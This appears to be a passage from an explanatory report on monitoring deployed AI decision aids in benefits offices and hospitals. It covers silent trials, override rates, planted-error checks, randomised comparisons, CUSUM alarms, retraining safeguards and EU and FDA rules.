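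Mixing people and AI may also slow the spread of errors. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories together. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups balanced variety and creativity better. In a preliminary study of how opinions spread, mixed networks ended up less polarised. Neither study measured the accuracy of professional decisions. Multiple sources of advice help only if they make different mistakes, and a model that has inherited its users' errors adds little variety.

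The evidence for accurate feedback is stronger. In the dot experiment, people improved when an algorithm repeatedly showed them the exact percentage, whereas Green and Chen's participants were misled by yes-or-no outcomes. A benefits office could come closer to this kind of accurate feedback by showing its officers how many claims of a certain type turned out to be fraudulent.

Accurate records also help the next model. Although the bias in the training labels was always 3 points, the network's bias ranged from 3 to 50 points, depending on how many labels were wrong. A benefits office that can't remove a slight bias from its records can still limit how much a model exaggerates it, for example by training the model on thoroughly investigated claims instead of officers' first impressions. Consistent records are not enough, because if officers all wrongly treat cash deposits as suspicious, the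 model will learn that mistake.

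## How to detect and stop a worsening loop

A benefits office's monthly figures can look good while its model sends investigators to the wrong claims and its officers slowly lose the ability to notice. To detect this, the office needs evidence that its ordinary work doesn't produce, and it has to start collecting some of that evidence before it introduces the AI.

### Before anyone sees the advice

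The office should first measure how many claims its officers get right without AI, how long each claim takes them, and whether they make more mistakes with some groups of claimants. It can't collect these figures later, because officers who have worked with an AI may no longer judge claims as they used to. The Polish colonoscopy centres could see a fall in unaided performance only because they had results from before they started using the software. But the centres' workload also changed over the same months, and a baseline doesn't show why results changed.

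The next step is a silent trial, in which the AI runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford Health Care did this with 12 models that predict laboratory test results. The models' accuracy on live patients differed from the estimates based on old records, so the researchers recommend using the live figures to decide whether to launch. Estimates from old records can mislead when developers select past cases using facts that nobody knew when the prediction was made. For instance, testing a fraud model only on completed claims leaves out the ones that claimants abandoned halfway.

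Silent trials also expose missing data and slow responses. But they can't show how staff will react to the advice or whether it will save them time, as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI*. The silent trial is the office's last chance to record how claims turn out before the AI influences anyone. The office should keep these records and mark them as unaffected, because they will be valuable for retraining the model.

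### What an override rate can and can't show

Once the AI is in use, the office should log four things for each claim: the officer's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and what turned out to be true. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on prostate biopsies, adds the model's version and the reason for accepting or rejecting its suggestion. The first judgement is the easiest to leave out, but without it the office can't tell whether an officer already agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

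Many organisations look only at how often staff override the AI. Using the terms of the earlier accuracy formula:

override rate = a × (1 − r1) + (1 − a) × r2

The override rate counts both the right and the wrong advice that officers reject, so officers who use the AI very differently can have the same rate. Suppose three officers each handle 1,000 claims with an AI that is right in 900 of them.

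| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 20 | 80 | 10% | 96% |
| Officer B | 90 | 10 | 10% | 82% |
| Officer C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

Officers A and B override the AI at the same rate, but A's overrides improve the results and B's make them much worse. Officer C accepts everything. C's record would look the same if the AI were always right, and in that case all of C's decisions would be correct.

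A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the use of chest X-ray software at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one site and rose at the other. The researchers take the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, which it may be, but the readers may also have learned that the software was usually right. The study didn't check the AI's findings against correct answers, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform.

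To tell good judgement from blind acceptance, the office needs cases with known answers. It could mix closed claims into officers' work, attach wrong advice to a few of them, and count how many errors each officer catches. The office has to remove these claims before anybody acts on them. It should also keep them rare, since officers who expect traps will read more carefully. Having few test claims limits what the office can learn about any one officer. If an officer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

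The office should also test officers at regular intervals without any AI, to check whether they can still judge claims themselves. The planted errors test whether officers use that ability when advice is on the screen, and an officer could pass one test and fail the other.

### Comparison groups and random checks

A falling accuracy score can mean that a model is failing, or that people are acting on its warnings and preventing what it predicted. A hospital can tell which by hiding the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of the patients it flags will deteriorate. If about 40% of the flagged patients whose warnings were hidden deteriorate, but fewer of the others do, the model is still accurate and staff are preventing some of the deterioration it predicts.

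| Deteriorate when doctors see the warning | Deteriorate when the warning is hidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | The forecast is right and the warnings prevent harm |
| 10% | 10% | The forecast is now too high and the warnings achieve nothing |
| 40% | 40% | The forecast is right but the warnings achieve nothing |
| 50% | 40% | The forecast is right but the response to the warnings does harm |

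A hospital with only the first column couldn't tell the first row from the second and might retrain a model that was working well.

Random checks do a similar job when the problem is where people look. The benefits office could set aside some investigations for claims the AI had cleared. If 300 such checks found no fraud, the true rate among cleared claims would probably be below 1%. Investigators shouldn't know which claims came from the random sample, because they may search less hard when they expect to find nothing. Rotterdam's random checks showed how far its training data overstated rule-breaking.

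### Is it fair to withhold the AI?

Being in a comparison group can harm people. If the warnings in the first row of the table work as well as they seem to, hiding them for 30 flagged patients would cause about nine more to deteriorate. A hospital that already has good reason to believe the warnings work should not hide them to confirm it.

The usual defence of randomisation is equipoise, meaning that experts don't know which option is better. Corbin and colleagues say that randomised designs may be appropriate in that situation, and their software can randomise whether doctors see a prediction. Equipoise is common when a system is new, because many tools that performed well on old records have disappointed in use. It weakens as evidence builds, so a hospital should decide in advance what result would end the comparison.

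Random checks have drawbacks too. A family that did nothing suspicious has to produce bank statements, and most of Monedo's random loans went badly. An organisation can reduce the harm by keeping the sample small and using the least intrusive check that would settle the question.

**Staggered introduction** allows a comparison without permanently denying any office the AI. Four offices could start in January, April, July and October, in an order drawn at random. Until October, at least one office without the AI can be compared with those that have it, and most organisations can't launch everywhere at once anyway. But the comparison ends when the last office starts, so it can't detect a loop that takes two years to develop. Staggering each later update can partly solve this, though it compares the new version with the old one, not with unaided work.

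If a system displays a warning only above a cut-off, an organisation can also compare people just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are much alike, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the warning. Nobody loses a warning, but the result applies only to people near the cut-off. Another option is to give everyone access to the AI and randomly vary how strongly the organisation prompts staff to use it. This works only if the prompts change what staff do.

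### How many cases a check needs

In the Polish study, the share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed before and after to detect a fall that large:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here *p1* and *p2* are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall (the power) at 80%.

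7.85 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

The number rises steeply for smaller changes.

| Fall from 28.4% to | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 16.4% | 190 |
| 22.4% | 820 |
| 25.4% | 3,430 |

This rules out quick checks on individual doctors. The 19 Polish doctors did about 42 colonoscopies each in the three months before the software arrived. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to reach 820 and another five for the comparison. A manager who compared two three-month periods would mostly see noise. Even if nothing had changed, the rates of about six of the 19 doctors would move by ten points or more. If the manager tested every doctor at the 5% level, there would be a 62% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

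A hospital should therefore pool results across doctors and, where possible, across sites. Pooling can hide one doctor who is getting much worse, so the hospital still needs supervision and complaints to catch serious individual problems. Large effects can be detected with far fewer cases. The difference between 40% and 10% in the warning example would show up with about 30 flagged patients in each group.

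### Checking after every case

Waiting for 820 cases means that a problem can continue for months before anyone looks. Sequential monitoring updates the evidence after each case. The most common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

new score = old score + points for the latest case, or 0 if that would be negative

The points depend on how likely each result is at the worse rate compared with the usual one. For the colonoscopy figures:

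- no growth found: ln(0.776 ÷ 0.716) = +0.080
- growth found: ln(0.224 ÷ 0.284) = −0.237

As long as doctors find growths in 28.4% of patients, the score keeps falling back towards zero. If the rate drops to 22.4%, the score climbs by about 0.009 per examination on average. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a limit.

With a limit of 4, the alarm would sound on average about 340 examinations after such a fall, and there would be a false alarm about once every 6,000 examinations. In the months after the software arrived, the four Polish centres did a combined total of about 216 unaided examinations a month. By pooling their results, they could have had a warning in under two months, whereas a single doctor would have needed about two and a half years. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

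These figures assume that the hospital knows its usual rate accurately and that its mix of patients stays the same. Luis and colleagues adjusted for each patient's age and sex to account for changes in that mix. They ran 5,000 simulations for each type of finding to set a limit with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. An alarm indicates only that something has changed, which could be the doctors, a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

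*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. The systems' forecasts often became badly calibrated before the systems got noticeably worse at ranking patients. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning, while outcome records took time to arrive. The decline was more closely linked to changes in how staff worked and recorded data than to changes in the patients. The study was observational and covered one organisation, but counting missing inputs takes so little effort that every user of such systems should do it.

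### Monitoring a model that changes its own outcomes

An ordinary CUSUM can mislead when doctors act on a model's predictions. Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, has worked on this problem with researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea of monitoring only patients who got no extra treatment, because treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. But doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so this group isn't representative. Suppose a model correctly rates 800 patients at 5% risk and 200 at 40%. Without treatment, 120 of the 1,000 (12%) would deteriorate. If doctors treat 160 of the high-risk patients, only 56 of the remaining 840 (6.7%) deteriorate. Compared with the 12%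 expected across all patients, this makes it look as if the model has begun to overestimate risk, although it hasn't changed.

The solution is to compare patients who had the same predicted risk. Among the untreated, 5% of the first group and 40% of the second still deteriorate, as forecast. This works if, among patients with the same score, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment. It can also work if doctors tend to treat the sicker patients, as long as this tendency stays the same over time. The untreated patients will then do better than forecast by a constant amount, and a real change will still be detectable.

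Doctors who trust the model too much can make this method much slower. In one simulation, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risk then changed mainly among high-risk patients, the change took much longer to detect because few of those patients remained untreated. Two remedies mentioned in the paper are warning staff against over-reliance and randomly withholding the model's recommendations where that is ethical.

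In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared six ways to monitor a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could offer each patient a follow-up appointment. Each method tracked average accuracy, accuracy within chosen groups, or whether any group's predicted risks were too extreme, using data from either doctors' ordinary decisions or randomised follow-up.

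The methods measure accuracy from ordinary decisions by giving more weight to patients who got an unusual decision, much like the correction for uneven police patrols. They fail when everyone in a group gets follow-up, which becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate.

The team simulated a sudden rise in readmissions and added a naive method that ignored the effect of follow-up. The naive method was the fastest to detect the rise when it affected every patient, but could be among the slowest when it affected only some. Watching for extreme predictions was consistently the most sensitive of the methods that accounted for follow-up. Its alarms are harder to interpret because they may come from a very small group or from a flaw the model had at launch.

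Randomised data sped up detection when the rise affected patients who got follow-up, but slowed it when the rise affected those who didn't. This happened because randomising moved patients from the larger group, without follow-up, to the smaller group that got it, leaving less evidence about the larger group. A hospital may therefore be able to monitor a model without randomising treatment, if its records include everything doctors consider when they decide. That condition is hard to meet, and the hospital can't confirm it from the records alone.

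These methods allow for a loop but don't test whether one exists. Ordinary tests for drift, meaning change in the data over time, can't distinguish a change the model caused from one that would have happened anyway. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard, which replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. A video website might predict that short videos will be popular and long ones won't, then swap the two predictions a week later. If people upload more short videos in the first week and more long ones in the second, the predictions are probably influencing what people make.

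The test worked well on simulated data and on three datasets to which the researchers had added a loop. When there was no loop, it still reported one in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings, although the statistical threshold was 1%. It also needs a period of deliberately arbitrary predictions that follow a pattern. A video website could accept that for a small share of its content, but a benefits office couldn't suspend payments that way. The website can use its real model for most items and the pattern for the rest, but the test then detects fewer loops.

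### When to investigate, suspend or go back

An office that decides what counts as a problem after seeing the figures will find reasons to carry on. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before launch. The plan should name the people responsible, how often they review results, the thresholds for action, and the conditions for returning to an earlier version or retiring the system. A benefits office's plan might include these rules:

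| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs double within a week | Investigate the data feed |
| Officers catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Investigate workload, training and the display |
| Random checks find twice the usual rate of fraud in cleared claims | Suspend automatic clearing |
| Wrong suspensions rise after a software update | Return to the earlier version |

When an AI system is causing serious harm, the team should suspend it before they can fully explain the problem, because finding the cause may take months. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes a useful middle course for hospitals, in which a model that crosses a threshold goes back to silent running while staff test it again. If they can't resolve the problem, they restore the earlier version.

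Restoring an earlier version fixes only the problems that the update caused. It won't help if claimants have changed, or if officers have learned the model's mistakes and keep making them without it. It also leaves in place the records that the faulty version helped create. The office needs enough people who can judge claims unaided, or it will hesitate to suspend a system that it knows is failing.

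### Safeguards for retraining

Before retraining a model, an organisation has to know which records the model influenced. Each record should therefore include the model version in use, whether anyone saw the advice and what they did next. Cases from the comparison group are the most valuable, because the AI did not influence them.

An organisation shouldn't use the same cases to retrain a model and to monitor it. Feng and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper that doing so can invalidate the calculation used to decide when to raise an alarm. They propose splitting incoming cases, using some to update the model and the rest only to monitor it.

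In the researchers' simulations, retraining also delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, the alarm sounded less than half of the time, often because the model had already corrected itself, which is good if the new data are sound. The researchers also studied a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. A version that wasn't retrained set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed well calibrated.

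*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that a model can become unstable if developers retrain it too often and decay if they retrain it too rarely. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, consider the extreme case of a model that updates after every patient. Each version then has only one new patient to be tested on, so they suggest testing the updating process as a whole. A patient whose health hasn't changed might also get a different risk score a week later, which a doctor would struggle to explain.

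Occasional updates are easier for most organisations to control. Developers should find out why performance fell before they retrain the model, and then repeat every test it passed before launch, as *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends. The new version can run silently beside the old one until it has performed well on live cases.

User feedback is a helpful extra check on updates, but it is easy to misread. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into a hospital's records system. Its developers tested each change in controlled experiments before releasing it. Over three months, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%. Median quality scores also rose by about 11 percentage points over seven versions, which suggests that the agent improved. Without those scores, the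 hospital couldn't have ruled out that doctors had got tired of reporting errors.

### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also take measures to deal with any such loops.

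This wording fits a system that updates itself continuously better than one like Rotterdam's, which the city retrained once a year, although the loop is the same. Article 10 fills part of the gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Neither article covers officers who learn a model's mistakes and repeat them when working without it.

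Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. These duties start on the same delayed dates as the rules on human oversight. The Act doesn't require a comparison group, so a provider could collect plenty of data and still be unable to tell whether a predicted harm was prevented or the prediction was wrong.

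In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under the seventh, developers should focus on how well the human-AI team performs, not only the model. Under the tenth, they should monitor models in real use and control the risks of retraining, including overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold for new patients), unintended bias and declining performance. Unlike Article 15(4), the principles cover the team as well as the software, but they aren't binding.

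The FDA lets a manufacturer get planned updates approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes each intended change, how it will retrain and test the model, and the likely effect. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor a device's performance after sale, and that September it asked the public how best to measure that performance. A change control plan is a good safeguard against careless retraining, but a device that is never updated can also get worse as its patients and the doctors using it change.

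### Monitoring in practice

Stanford Health Care has one of the best-documented schemes. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide its monitoring into three parts:

- system integrity: whether the software is running properly, and whether changes to other IT systems have disrupted it;
- performance: whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes;
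- impact: whether it still benefits doctors and patients.

Each system's plan states what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act and what they should do. The hospital uses the results to decide which systems to update, change or withdraw. This is better than a dashboard that nobody is required to read. However, the paper was written by people involved in the scheme and doesn't test whether the scheme improves patients' outcomes. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is expensive for hospitals with few resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success.

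*IMPACC Monitoring* explains how the University of California, San Francisco chose measures to monitor software that writes doctors' notes. A panel scored each possible measure from 1 to 9 and kept those that got at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This is a practical way to start, but a comparison group could easily score below 5 for feasibility even when it is the only way to answer the question.

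More US hospitals use AI than monitor it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after introducing them. That year, 70.7% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% had checked them for bias, up from 45%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a single check could count the same as a continuous programme.

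*Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care* (Murray, Sendak and colleagues) describes a conference panel with speakers from UCSF, Duke, Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, which started from the premise that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring. Manufacturers do little to fill the gap, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

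Most health systems lack the staff and money for full monitoring, according to IHI, a US organisation that works to improve healthcare. A small hospital could start with a baseline, a silent trial and a log of first judgements, and pool its results with other hospitals that use the same system. Luis and colleagues' platform suggests a way to pool results. Each hospital analyses its own records and shares only summary figures, so no patient's data leave the hospital.
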